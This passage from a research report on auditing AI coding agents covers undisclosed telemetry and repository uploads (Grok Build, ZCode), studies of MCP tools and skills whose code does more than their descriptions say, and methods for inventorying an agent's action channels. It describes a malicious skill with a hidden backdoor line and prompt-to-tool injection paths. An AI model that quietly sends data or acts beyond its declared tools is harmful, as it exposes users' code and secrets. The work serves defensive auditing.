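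Codex can export logs and traces through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, to a destination the customer chooses. The export is off by default. When it is on, Codex removes the text of user prompts from its logs unless the customer enables prompt logging, but the record of each tool result includes a snippet of the output. A team could therefore leave prompt logging off and still export part of a confidential file that the agent had read.

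Until March 2026, Codex users could also easily export content by accident. Codex has separate settings for logs and traces, but *feat(otel): safe tracing* (owenlin0, 2026), a change to Codex's source code, explains that turning on traces could also export events written for the logs, including raw tool arguments and output. OpenAI's security staff wanted that detail in the logs, but its engineers needed the traces only to find out what was slow. The change kept the content in the logs and left mostly durations, sizes and counts in the traces.

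An auditor also has to distinguish a vendor's statistics from a customer's own monitoring, because the settings have similar names. In Codex, setting the OpenTelemetry exporter to "none" does not affect the metrics sent to OpenAI. In Claude Code, `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` stops statistics from being sent to Anthropic, while `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY`, described in Anthropic's *Monitoring*, starts an export to the customer's collector.

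### Updates, remote settings and address checks

An update check can reveal very little. OpenClaw's daily check contains its version, the operating system and the type of processor. According to OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks*, the program sends nothing else on its own, and feature statistics are off unless the user turns them on. A widely used agent can therefore do without feature statistics by default, though its developers presumably know less about how people use it.

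Installing the update matters more for an audit because it can change the program after an auditor has examined it. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists automatic updates as on by default.

A vendor can also change a program's behaviour without updating it, by changing settings that the program downloads. When Pye turned on statistics in JetBrains' editor, the editor downloaded a configuration that specified which events to record and how to batch them. Blocking that download stopped the editor from sending any statistics, because it never received the list of events to record.

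Claude Code runs a safety check on web addresses. Before the agent fetches a page, the program sends the page's host name to Anthropic, which compares it with a list of unsafe sites. The program doesn't send the rest of the address or the page's contents.

The address check runs even if a company uses Claude through Amazon or Google to keep its data away from Anthropic. The host name it sends can be sensitive, for example when it belongs to an unannounced product. If the company blocks Anthropic's server on its network, Claude Code's web fetches fail until someone turns off the check. Anthropic's list of connections for administrators includes the address check, update checks and model catalogue downloads, each of which can be turned off separately.

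### What the traffic showed

Pye tested whether opting out worked, and the results varied:

- **GitHub Copilot** still contacted three telemetry addresses after Pye set telemetry to "off". Requests to two of them had no body, but their headers included an identifier and version details. Requests to the third seemed unaffected by the setting.
- **Zed** sent one report before Pye could finish opting out on the welcome screen. Pye could prevent this only by creating the settings file before opening the program for the first time.
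- **Cursor** sent apparently the same telemetry with Privacy Mode on and off, and uploaded project files in both modes. Pye found no setting for telemetry and concluded that Privacy Mode was mainly about training.

These results are more than a year old, and at least one product has changed since. When Pye tested version 0.9.0 of Codex in 2025, it contacted only OpenAI's model service and sent no separate telemetry. By May 2026, Codex was sending usage metrics by default.

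Telemetry can also go to a different recipient than the one in the documentation. Anthropic's May 2026 page describes Claude Code's metrics as going to Anthropic, but McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* found usage metrics going to the monitoring company Datadog. Datadog may be handling them on Anthropic's behalf, but a firewall rule based on the documentation would not cover Datadog's address.

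Blocking telemetry on the network caused no loss of function in the five products where Pye tried it, but Gemini CLI attempted to send about 150 times as much telemetry data, probably because it kept retrying. Blocking is harder with Cursor, which used the same few domains for telemetry and for its AI features.

Some vendors collect data on their own servers, where no setting on the user's machine can stop it. Zed lets users turn off statistics and crash reports from the editor, but not the collection of data when they use its hosted AI.

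### Two agents that uploaded whole projects

In July 2026, the independent researcher cereblab analysed the traffic of Grok Build, then a command-line coding agent from xAI (also called SpaceXAI), in *What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI*. The researcher told the agent to reply "OK" and open no files. According to CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), the agent uploaded the whole project anyway, including a Git history that still contained keys deleted months earlier.

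Grok Build's upload was separate from the model request. In a test on a 12 GB project, the model needed 192 KB of data, while Grok Build uploaded 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much (Huxiu, *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议*, 2026). Turning off the setting for improving the model did not stop the upload. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

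Uploading whole projects was not standard practice among coding agents. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and Codex did not upload a bundle of the whole project. Gemini CLI did not upload one while idle, but it ran out of quota before finishing a realistic task.

On July 13, xAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its servers, `disable_codebase_upload`, without releasing a new version of the program. cereblab found no uploads in six further tests. xAI could presumably restart them the same way.

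xAI responded publicly by pointing users to a `/privacy` command that turned off data retention and deleted earlier uploads. cereblab objected that this controlled what xAI kept, not what Grok Build sent, and that uploading should have been off by default. Elon Musk then promised to delete all the data that users had already uploaded, and the company published the program's source code. Nobody outside the company has been able to verify the deletion. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that developers whose projects contained keys or passwords may need to replace them.

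A similar case followed in September 2026 with ZCode, a coding agent from the Chinese company Zhipu. A blogger called ferstar, investigating unusual disk use, found an encrypted file of about 313 MB. It contained a copy of a project with roughly 42,000 files, more than 80% of which were project history. 林 and 郑 report that ZCode uploaded such copies before each request to the model and after each task, as long as the user was logged in. ZCode's filter for password files didn't apply to the history.

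Neither of the two ZCode settings that appeared relevant stopped the upload. One controlled whether Zhipu trained on the data, and the other controlled whether its servers indexed it. As with `/privacy` in Grok Build, a user could choose the option that sounded private and still send everything, so an auditor needs to check whether a setting stops data from leaving or only limits what the vendor does with it afterwards.

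Zhipu apologised and said it had fixed the problem. It attributed the uploads to a feature that had been on by default and writes a guide to the user's project, and said it destroyed the data once each guide was finished. It also promised to publish the source code and bring in outside reviewers. 林 and 郑 point out that this doesn't explain why uploads happened before every request, or why they included so much history when ZCode's documentation says the guide doesn't use it.

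## How often tool and skill declarations leave something out

An agent's tool list omits link previews, start-up hooks and usage reports because they aren't tools. A listed tool's description may also cover only part of what its code does, and a skill's scripts may do more than its summary describes.

Several research teams have measured this by comparing declarations with the files that make the tools or skills work. Three large studies published in 2026 reported headline mismatch rates of 11%, 80% and 59%. The rates differ so much mainly because the teams counted different things, and only some of the mismatches are omissions.

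### Tool descriptions and the code behind them

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined tools from MCP servers written in Python. They use the term *description-code inconsistency* for a mismatch between the entry a model sees and the code that runs. Their example is a tool described as looking up the weather in a city. The code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and sends an analytics event reporting the query.

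The developer may have a harmless reason for this, such as improving later recommendations. But an auditor working from the description would miss three of the four effects.

Shi and colleagues define the problem formally. A tool is inconsistent if

F(claimed) ≠ F(actual), or E(actual) ⊄ E(claimed)

where F is the tool's main function and E is the set of effects it has on its surroundings, such as changed files or transmitted data. The first condition covers differences in both directions, including a tool that does less than it promises. The second covers only effects that the description omits. The team divides these into seven types, which it illustrates with variations on a file-search tool.

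| Type | What the description offers | What the code does | Does the description omit an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files | Also searches cloud storage | Yes |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files | Searches only local files | No |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files | Deletes a file | Yes, and the promised search never happens |
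| Ambiguous functionality | "Process" local files | Searches them | Hard to say |
| Heavy resource use | Search local files | First builds an index of the whole disk | Yes |
| Changed state | Search local files | First loosens the folder's access permissions | Yes |
| Data leakage | Search local files | Also uploads the search term to a remote server | Yes |

The team's software, DCIChecker, compares each tool with its description in four steps:

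1. It finds the tool in the server's source code and extracts the name, input format and description that a model would see.
2. It collects the function that starts the tool, the helper functions it calls (up to three levels deep) and any sensitive operations, such as network requests.
3. It asks a Claude model whether the description and the code are consistent. In a separate prompt, it asks whether they are inconsistent.
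4. If the two answers differ, it gives the model both explanations and asks for a final decision.

The third step was useful because the wording of the question made a large difference. On 400 tools that people had also checked, the first prompt alone found 47% of the real inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no inconsistency. A study that used only one of these prompts could have reported a very different rate for the same tools.

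### From 11.2% of tools to the share that omit something

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It checked the 17,030 tools that had descriptions and found 1,907 (11.2%) inconsistent. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool.

Undeclared side effects, the last three types in the table, were the main problem in 24.8% of the inconsistent tools. That is about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those audited. Undeclared functionality is also an omission. It accounted for less than 35.4% of cases, which was the share of the most common type, overclaiming. Together, undeclared functionality and side effects therefore affected between 2.8% and 6.7% of audited tools.

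This range depends on the researchers' decision to count each tool under one main type, although a tool can have several problems. One real tool offered to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Shi and colleagues list it under both overclaiming and data leakage. If its main type was overclaiming, the 2.8% doesn't include it, even though it sends entire documents off the machine.

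The 11.2% also leaves out 2,170 tools that had no description. Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers didn't realise that the Python software for building MCP servers can take a tool's description from a comment in the code, and that without a comment the description is blank. Together, blank and inconsistent descriptions account for 4,077 of 19,200 tools, or 21%.

To check DCIChecker's accuracy, the researchers reviewed 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the passed tools were not. DCIChecker found 97% of the inconsistent tools in this sample, but flagged tools made up half the sample and only 11% of the full set. If the same share of all 15,123 passed tools (2.5%) were inconsistent, DCIChecker missed about 380. The true rate of inconsistency would then be about 13%, and DCIChecker would have found about 83% of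 the inconsistent tools. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five missed tools.

About 8% of the servers (183) had three or more inconsistent tools each, and these servers accounted for 60% of all cases. Shi and colleagues think that tools on the same server often share templates and writing habits. An auditor who finds one misleading description on a server therefore has good reason to read the code of its other tools.

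An earlier study focused more narrowly on omissions and found undocumented high-risk operations in about 13% of 10,240 MCP servers, according to *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Shi and colleagues' figure of 35% is much higher, but it includes servers whose only fault was a description that overstated what they could do.

### Skills compared with their metadata

Wu, Li and Liu work at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, examined 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's public registry. Their method, Behavioral Integrity Verification, sorts what a skill can do into 29 capabilities, such as writing files, making web requests and transmitting credentials. For a skill s, D(s) is the set of capabilities its metadata declares, and A(s) is the set found in its code and written instructions. There are two ways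 for them to differ:

- undeclared capabilities: U(s) = A(s) − D(s)
- unused declarations: O(s) = D(s) − A(s)

U(s) is the undercount for one skill. Suppose a skill declares that it reads files and makes web requests, but it actually reads files and runs shell commands. The skill has two deviations, an undeclared capability (the shell) and an unused declaration (the web requests), and only the undeclared capability is an omission.

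The researchers found at least one deviation in 80.0% of skills. A skill counts towards that figure even if its only deviation was declaring a capability it never used, such as web access, so the share of skills that left something out may be lower.

Wu and colleagues used a program to group similar deviations. The 80.0% figure covers only skills with deviations that fitted into a group, and it counts skills that share a name once. Counting every skill separately and including the ungrouped deviations gives 91.0%, but this figure also mixes deviations in both directions.

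Of the 250,706 deviations, 135,187 were undeclared capabilities, an average of 2.7 per skill, and the other 115,519 were unused declarations. This average doesn't show what share of skills omitted something, because one skill can have many undeclared capabilities and another none.

Wu and colleagues' numbers are also higher because they count only a skill's metadata as its declaration. The metadata is in the header of the skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, and the instructions for the agent come after it. Wu and colleagues treat these instructions as part of the skill's behaviour. If the header says that a skill publishes reports, and the instructions openly tell the agent to run an upload script, running the script can count as undeclared, even though anyone who read the whole file would know about it. However, the metadata may be all that a user or model sees when choosing a skill, since harnesses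 such as Deep Agents load the full instructions only when a task needs them.

Two checks of the method's accuracy gave different results. In the first, two people reviewed 150 deviations to see whether the evidence showed that the skill had the capability. Both reached a decision on 122, and the evidence supported the claim in 88% to 98% of those, depending on how their disagreements are resolved. In the second, two language models not used in the original analysis reviewed 167 claims about capabilities and judged only 61% correct overall. Their judgments often differed, so the error rate is uncertain. A panel that also included the model used in the original analysis estimated that the method found about 65% to 70% of capabilities. The total of 135,187 may therefore include many false findings and miss many real omissions.

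### How many omissions are deliberate

Wu and colleagues attribute 81.1% of deviations to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Deviations include declared capabilities that a skill never used as well as undeclared ones that it did use, so the 81.1% isn't the share of undeclared capabilities that were honest mistakes. Documentation error, the largest single cause, consists mostly of unused declared capabilities. The 81.1% also includes 8,004 deviations that the researchers' software couldn't classify as either oversight or adversarial intent.

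By contrast, the adversarial labels apply mostly to undeclared capabilities, since an attacker has little reason to declare an ability the skill lacks. If all of them did, they would cover about 31% of the undeclared capabilities in the grouped data. Most omissions would still be oversights, but their share could be closer to 69% than 81%.

The software labelled 56% of undeclared credential capabilities as adversarial, compared with 10% of those for files and 12% of those for running programs. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with undeclared access to passwords and keys. However, the software assigned these labels using rules and a language model, and the human check didn't cover them.

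One malicious skill the researchers studied was for editing presentations. Its metadata declared only file access, but a line hidden in one of its scripts tried every 30 seconds to give an outside server control of the machine. A language model reviewed the skill and judged it safe, but the mismatch between the declared file access and the code was enough to flag the skill.

### Counting the whole skill file as the declaration

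The rate is much lower if everything in `SKILL.md` counts as the declaration. In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 4,556 skills that contain code, from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community collections. Two reviewers compared each skill's code with its entire `SKILL.md` file. In 428 skills, or 9.4%, the code did something relevant to security that the file didn't cover.

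In a further 1,106 skills (24.3%), the code was more specific than the description but stayed within its scope. For example, a description may say that a skill produces a report, while the code saves the report to a particular folder. He and colleagues don't count this as an inconsistency, though how much detail a description should contain is partly a matter of judgement. If they did count it, their inconsistency rate would rise from 9.4% to 34%.

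The most common omission involved credentials. Among the 413 inconsistent skills that the team's software had also detected, 212 used a credential and sent it to an outside service without declaring it. Many of these may be ordinary skills that need an API key to use an online service, and their authors may have thought this too obvious to mention. An auditor still needs to know which keys an agent uses and where it sends them.

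Human review makes this rate easier to trust than one produced entirely by a language model. However, each reviewer covered all 4,556 skills in about nine working days, or about one skill a minute. That is enough time to notice an obvious network request but hardly enough to follow data through several files, so the reviewers may have missed subtler omissions.

### A permission field that does not restrict anything

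Skill authors can also list tools in an optional metadata field called `allowed-tools`, which approves those tools in advance. In Claude Code, if a skill lists the shell, the agent can run shell commands for that skill without asking the user each time. Despite the field's name, the agent can still use other tools under the usual approval rules.

Suppose a skill for tidying notes lists only file reading in `allowed-tools`, but its instructions include running a script. The agent can still request the shell, and the user will see an approval prompt if the settings normally require one. Removing `allowed-tools` from the skill would bring back prompts for reading files, but it wouldn't remove access to any tool.

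*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot CLI also uses the `allowed-tools` field for advance approval. GitHub's documentation includes a skill that converts images with a bundled script and can approve the shell in advance, so a reviewer has to read the script as well as the list of approved tools. Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, that removes tools for the turn in which the skill runs.

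In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately skill authors fill in `allowed-tools`. They scanned 6,309 skill listings in July and August 2026, 3,947 from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already get more scrutiny, and those that nobody appeared to use. A Claude model read all of each skill's files and recorded what the skill could do.

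The metadata was readable in 6,061 listings, and only 770 of those, or 12.7%, declared any tools. The researchers compared these declarations with the skills' files, with the following results:

| Result | Listings | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration omits something but lists nothing extra | 300 | 39% |
| Declaration lists something extra but omits nothing | 147 | 19% |
| Declaration does both | 157 | 20% |
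| Declaration matches | 166 | 22% |

In total, 457 declarations, or 59%, understated what the skill could do. The researchers found some support for this when they ran the skills in a sandbox. Of the 91 skills that had declarations and used a comparable capability, 54 used one they hadn't declared.

The 59% covers only authors who filled in the field. Across the full sample, 4,431 listings had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands or making network requests. At least 3,661 of these had no readable tool declaration, since only 770 listings in the sample had one. For anyone using the field as an inventory, missing declarations are a bigger problem than inaccurate ones.

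Pandey and colleagues also excluded credentials and environment access from the comparison, although these are among the most sensitive capabilities. `allowed-tools` provides no way to declare that a skill reads passwords, keys or environment values. Skill authors can mention such needs in a separate free-text field, but software can't reliably check that text against the code. Including these capabilities would therefore have made every listing that used them look inaccurate. As a result, a declaration can match on everything the researchers compared even if the skill reads an API key.

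The 59% also combines two marketplaces with very different rates. On ClawHub, 88% of declarations understated the skill, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The marketplaces contributed almost equal numbers of declarations (388 and 382), and a different mix could have produced any overall rate between 31% and 88%. Individual publishers may also have a large influence, since one supplied 266 of the study's listings.

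Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built and operates the scanner, and the authors acknowledge their interest in it. Nobody outside the company has evaluated it, and other researchers can't repeat the analysis because the prompts are proprietary and the full results are unavailable. The human reviews looked for malicious skills the scanner had missed or harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, so they don't show how accurately it identified capabilities. The count of 770 declarations is fairly reliable because it requires only reading a metadata field, but the 59% depends much more on the scanner's judgement.

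Careful maintenance can increase the number of declarations without making them very informative. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a curated library in which 100 of 163 skills fill in `allowed-tools`, a far higher share than in the two marketplaces. But 94 of those 100 list a shell, which can do so many things that readers can learn little about any particular skill from the list.

### Why phone apps had the opposite problem

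Researchers have made similar comparisons for Android apps, browser extensions and skills for Amazon's Alexa. Pandey and colleagues point out that developers on those platforms usually asked for more permissions than they needed. They attribute the difference to enforcement. Asking for an unnecessary permission breaks nothing, but a phone app can't use the camera without the camera permission, so a developer who leaves it out soon finds that the feature doesn't work.

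An author who leaves the shell out of `allowed-tools` may never notice, because the skill still works and the user just sees another permission prompt. Authors tended to overstate file reading, which corresponds to a particular tool, and to understate shell and network access. A script can make a web request through the shell without using the agent's web tool, so an author may not think of the skill as using the network.

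A skill that declares too few tools misleads reviewers, but users still get approval prompts for whatever it omits, while one that declares too many removes the prompts for tools it doesn't need. The 304 listings that declared too much may therefore be a more direct risk to users than the 300 that only declared too little. In the survey of project settings described earlier, Kapner and colleagues treated a skill's advance approval of a broad range of tools as a security exposure for the same reason.

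Stricter enforcement might reverse the pattern for skills. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed permission list and software that by default blocks anything a skill hasn't been authorised to do. Skill developers would then have a strong reason to declare everything their skills need, but they might also start requesting permissions they don't need, as phone app developers did.

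In at least one study of skills, undeclared behaviour was the least common of three kinds of inconsistency. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, had people review 633 skills, of which 500 were the most downloaded on ClawHub and 133 came from a set built to test attacks. The reviewers recorded 442 inconsistencies. In 218 cases the skill didn't do something it promised, in 183 its behaviour conflicted with its description, and in 41 it did something it hadn't declared.

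Those 41 cases come from at most 41 skills, or 6.5% of the sample, although some of the conflicts may also involve undisclosed actions. More than half of the 500 popular skills had some kind of inconsistency, but treating that as the rate of hidden behaviour would greatly exaggerate the problem, because undeclared behaviour made up only about 9% of the inconsistencies in the whole sample.

### The rates compared

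| Study | What the researchers counted | What counted as the declaration | Errors included | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, June 2026 | MCP tools with descriptions | Name, input format and description | Both directions | 1,907 of 17,030 (11.2%) | Code analysis and a language model |
| Shi and colleagues, June 2026 | MCP tools with descriptions | Name, input format and description | Undeclared side effects as the main problem | About 473 of 17,030 (2.8%) | Code analysis and a language model |
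| Wu and colleagues, May 2026 | Skills | Metadata | Both directions | 39,933 of 49,943 (80.0%) | Code analysis and a language model |
| He and colleagues, May 2026 | Skills that contain code | The whole `SKILL.md` file | Omissions | 428 of 4,556 (9.4%) | Human review |
| Pandey and colleagues, October 2026 | Skill listings that declare tools | The `allowed-tools` field | Omissions | 457 of 770 (59%) | A language model reading all the files |
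| Meng and colleagues, August 2026 | Popular skills and attack tests | Everything the skill claims to do | Undeclared behaviour | At most 41 of 633 (6.5%) | Human review |

The three headline rates, 11.2%, 80.0% and 59%, shouldn't be averaged because they measure different things. The first is a share of tools, the second a share of skills, and the third a share of the small minority of listings that declare tools. The first two also count declarations that overstate what a tool or skill does. Weighting the studies by size would still combine these different kinds of error. Their samples may also overlap, since several teams collected skills from the same marketplaces.

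The estimates are much closer when they count only omissions from a full description. They are then 2.8% to 6.7% for MCP tools, 9.4% for skills with code and at most 6.5% in the sample of mostly popular skills. These still shouldn't be averaged, and all three may be too low because the reviewers and software missed some cases. But they suggest that most descriptions of tools and skills cover the main security-relevant behaviour, at least in outline. The permission field is a much worse source of information than the full description, as the 59% figure shows.

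The right omission rate depends on which declarations an auditor plans to read. For descriptions of MCP tools, 2.8% to 6.7% is a rough starting point. An auditor who relies on `allowed-tools` should expect to find nothing declared there in about seven of every eight skills.

### Why these are not rates for whole agents

All of these studies examine tools or skills separately from the agents that use them. A study like that of Shi and colleagues might find that all four of the imaginary office agent's declared tools are described accurately, an error rate of 0%. The tool list would still cover only four of the agent's seven action channels.

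Multiplying the tool rates doesn't give an agent rate either. If 2.8% of tools have undeclared side effects and an agent has 20 tools, the chance that at least one has them seems to be

1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰ ≈ 43%

But this calculation assumes that errors occur independently, and Shi and colleagues found them concentrated on a small share of servers. An agent that gets all its tools from one well-documented server probably has a risk below 43%, while an agent that uses a badly documented server may have a higher risk. Even a correct version would cover only omissions within tools.

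Nobody appears to have published an undercount rate for whole agents as of December 2026. The survey by Kapner and colleagues comes closer in some ways because it covers the settings of complete projects, but it counts risky settings without checking whether the tool list includes the actions they allow. Pye's traffic tests show that agents send data outside their declared tools, but the tests cover seven products and don't compare the traffic with a complete list of each agent's channels.

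To measure a whole-agent rate, researchers would need a sample of agents as people use them, with their chat programs, editors and settings. They would need to record each agent's tool list, find its other channels independently, and state whether they were counting mechanisms, effects or destinations. They would also need to repeat the work after updates, since a new version can add a channel without changing the tool list.

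## Building an inventory from code and settings

An auditor can measure the undercount for a single agent by listing its channels and comparing them with its tool list. Much of this work consists of reading the agent's code and settings. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda for making agents more reliable, includes prompts, tool schemas, policies, memory settings and workflow structure among the things people can check before an agent runs. The auditor also has to check software outside the agent's own code, such as the chat program that displays its replies.

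An imaginary support assistant for an online shop has two tools listed in its documentation: `search_docs`, which searches the shop's help articles, and `create_ticket`, which opens a case for a human colleague. Customers use the assistant through a chat window on the shop's website, and the shop copies the assistant's replies to a Slack channel so that supervisors can read them.

### The order of work

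1. Record the exact version and deployment. That means the versions of the framework, the model and each MCP server, plus the settings files, the account the agent runs under and the date. The shop's test copy has no Slack channel, so an inventory of the test copy would miss a channel that customers' data really passes through.
2. List the declared tools, using the code that registers them and the list that each MCP server returns. Here they are `search_docs` and `create_ticket`.
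3. Add the framework's defaults for that version. The shop's framework saves every conversation to a log file on the server's disk.
4. Follow each handoff, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for every agent it leads to. The assistant can hand off to a refund agent, which has a tool called `issue_refund` and runs on a different company's model.
5. Read the settings and hooks at every level, including the user's, the project's and the organisation's. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that read only the settings in a user's profile, so it missed any MCP server that a project declared in its own files. The support assistant has a start-up hook that replaces its copy of the returns policy with the latest one.
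6. Inspect the MCP servers and skills, including their scripts and any other programs they start. `search_docs` comes from a local MCP server, which runs as a separate process. Its settings don't fix a version, so the process may download newer code whenever it starts.
7. List every program that displays the agent's output. The chat window loads images from any host, and Slack previews links.
8. List the background traffic. The framework sends traces to its vendor, including prompts and tool results.

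For each channel, the auditor then answers the same four questions as before, which form the columns of the table below. If the auditor can't answer a question from the code and settings, the entry should read "unknown", because readers can easily mistake a blank for "none".

| Channel | Trigger | Program that carries it out | What it changes or sends | Where to look for a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
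| `search_docs` | The model's request | Local MCP server | Sends the search text to a hosted search service | Transcript |
| `create_ticket` | The model's request | Ticket company's service | Creates a case with the customer's details | Transcript, ticket system |
| Handoff | The model's request | Framework | Sends the conversation to a second model provider | Transcript |
| `issue_refund` | The refund agent's request | Payment company's service | Pays the customer | Refund agent's transcript, payment records |
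| Image loading | An image address in a reply | Customer's browser | Sends the address to the host it names | Browser |
| Link preview | A link in a reply copied to Slack | Slack's servers | Sends the address to the host it names | Slack's logs |
| Trace export | Each step of a run | Framework | Sends prompts and tool results to the framework's vendor | Vendor's dashboard |
| Start-up hook | The assistant starts | A script | Replaces the returns policy on disk | Unknown |
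| MCP process | The assistant starts | Package installer | Downloads and runs the server's current version | Installer's log, if it keeps one |
| Local log | Each message | Framework | Writes the conversation to disk | The log itself |

The documentation therefore covers 2 of the 10 known channels. Someone who had read only the documentation would not know that the assistant can pay out money and send a customer's details to a stranger's server.

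The figure depends on which tool list the auditor starts from. If the framework shows handoffs to the model as tools, as OpenAI's SDK does, the assistant's tool list covers 3 of the 10 channels. Adding the refund agent's list brings that to 4. No agent's tool list includes the other six.

The figure also depends on how thoroughly the auditor has searched. If *u* channels remain undiscovered, the documentation covers 2 / (10 + *u*) of the channels, so two more would lower the figure to 17%. The figure would rise if a channel turned out to be inactive, perhaps because someone had already turned off previews in Slack.

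### Following handoffs automatically

AgentFlow, the program by Wang and colleagues, traces handoffs between agents from source code. Tracing every handoff by hand is slow and error-prone in a program with dozens of agents. AgentFlow represents an agent program as a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (such as tools and skills), stored memory and control policies (such as approval rules). Component links show what each agent has, control links show what it can call or hand off to, and data links show where information can travel.

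In the example mentioned earlier, a research agent can search the web and hand off to an operations agent that can send email. AgentFlow builds the graph as follows:

1. It recognises the framework's own constructs, such as the marker that turns a function into a tool and the `handoff` entry in the research agent's definition.
2. It traces each name back to its definition. The `send_email` entry in the operations agent's tool list leads to an MCP tool that requires approval for every call.
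3. It records separate facts. The research agent can call the web search and can transfer to the operations agent. The operations agent can call the email tool, subject to the approval rule.
4. It joins these facts into a path: research agent → operations agent → approval → email.

The data links show that the two agents also share a stored session, so text from a web page can reach the operations agent through memory as well as through the handoff.

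An ordinary code scanner could easily miss this path, because nothing in the research agent's definition calls the email tool; the framework makes that connection. *Agent Audit* (2026), which presents another scanner for agent programs, notes that three widely used general scanners do not recognize an agent's tools or MCP settings.

AgentFlow can't predict whether the model will search, hand off or send anything, so it records every path the program permits. This suits an inventory, which should cover everything an agent can do, even actions it rarely takes.

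Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects built with five frameworks: LangChain (including LangGraph), CrewAI, OpenAI's Agents SDK, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. They looked for *prompt-to-tool risks*, where prompt text can influence an agent, the agent can reach a sensitive tool, and the agent's output can become that tool's input. The paper's headline figure of 238 such risks is a count of affected projects, 4.4% of the total. Those projects contained 4,357 separate findings, and 129 of the projects had at least one path to a tool that sends data out.

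Two of the authors checked a sample of 100 reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. Another 25 contained a real path from a prompt to a tool, but AgentFlow had overestimated the tool's danger, for instance when the tool only read a local file. Those 25 would be false alarms in a list of vulnerabilities but would still belong in an inventory. The authors also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed.

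They compared AgentFlow with two simpler tools on 60 projects:

| Tool | Projects analysed | Median nodes per project | Median links per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 17 | 28 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 2.5 | 2 |

The counts of what each tool found were not checked against a correct list, so a larger graph could include errors. But the simpler tools clearly left out a lot. Neither recovered data links or approval rules in this test, and Agent-Wiz found a median of zero links, so it typically listed a project's parts without connecting them.

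AgentFlow covers only programs that developers build with a framework. Wang and colleagues exclude finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and agents that people assemble without writing much code, so AgentFlow doesn't cover the hooks, trust dialogs and message previews in those products. If it supported the shop's framework, AgentFlow would probably find the support assistant's handoff and refund tool, which would raise the number of known channels from two to four. The Slack previews and the customer's browser don't appear in the agent's code.

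### Working out what an MCP server can do

For an MCP server, the auditor first needs to know which code runs when the model calls each tool. The scanner in *Agent Smith in Action* looks for where a server registers its tools, and a language model proposes a handler for each tool name. The scanner accepts a match only after checking it against the source code, regardless of the model's confidence. It then collects the handler and the local functions it calls, so a reviewer has a short piece of code to read for each tool.

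*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) generates a permission manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access a server needs, such as reading files, running commands and connecting to the network. The permission types are adapted from Android's. One language model reads the server's code and documentation and writes five drafts, giving a reason for each permission. A second model merges the drafts into the final manifest.

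To test the generated manifests, two of the authors wrote their own for 48 popular servers, 24 each. With 17 possible permissions per server, this gave 816 yes-or-no judgments. The generated manifests matched 787 of these (96%). In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the generated manifest left out a permission. The two versions were identical for 28 of the 48 servers.

The 96% makes the method look more thorough than it is, because most of the judgments were easy. Few servers use a camera or Bluetooth, and a correct "no" counts as much as a correct "yes". Bühler and colleagues also generated manifests for 296 servers, which had on average about 2.9 of the four most common permissions each. If the 48 servers were similar, people would have listed roughly 150 permissions for them, and the 23 omissions would be about 15% of those, or somewhat less once rarer permissions are included. The paper gives a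 recall of 0.96, which would normally mean that the method found 96% of the permissions people listed. With 23 omissions, a recall that high would require about 12 permissions per server, so this figure may also count correct "no" answers.

The authors also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. About three quarters didn't reply. Seventeen accepted the manifest as correct and complete, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% is the share of acceptances among the 21 developers who reached a decision. One developer objected that permission to read environment values should name the values the server uses. An auditor needs the same detail about network access, since "connects to the network" doesn't show where the data goes. AgentBound asks the user to approve specific folders and hosts when the server starts, so a complete inventory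 has to include those choices.

AgentBound can also run the server in a container that blocks anything the manifest doesn't allow. If the manifest left out a permission the server needs, a feature would then break and someone would probably notice, as with the phone permissions described earlier.

A simpler method is to search the code for words and expressions associated with particular capabilities. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which searches Python code and tool descriptions this way. For example, a call that starts another program indicates that the server can run commands. Other capabilities it looks for include reading and writing files, sending and receiving network traffic, and reading environment values. mcp-sec-audit then gives the server a risk score and suggests restrictions, such as making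 a folder read-only.

Its authors tested the scan in three ways:

- They wrote a sample tool that ran commands, used files and contacted the network. The scan found all three.
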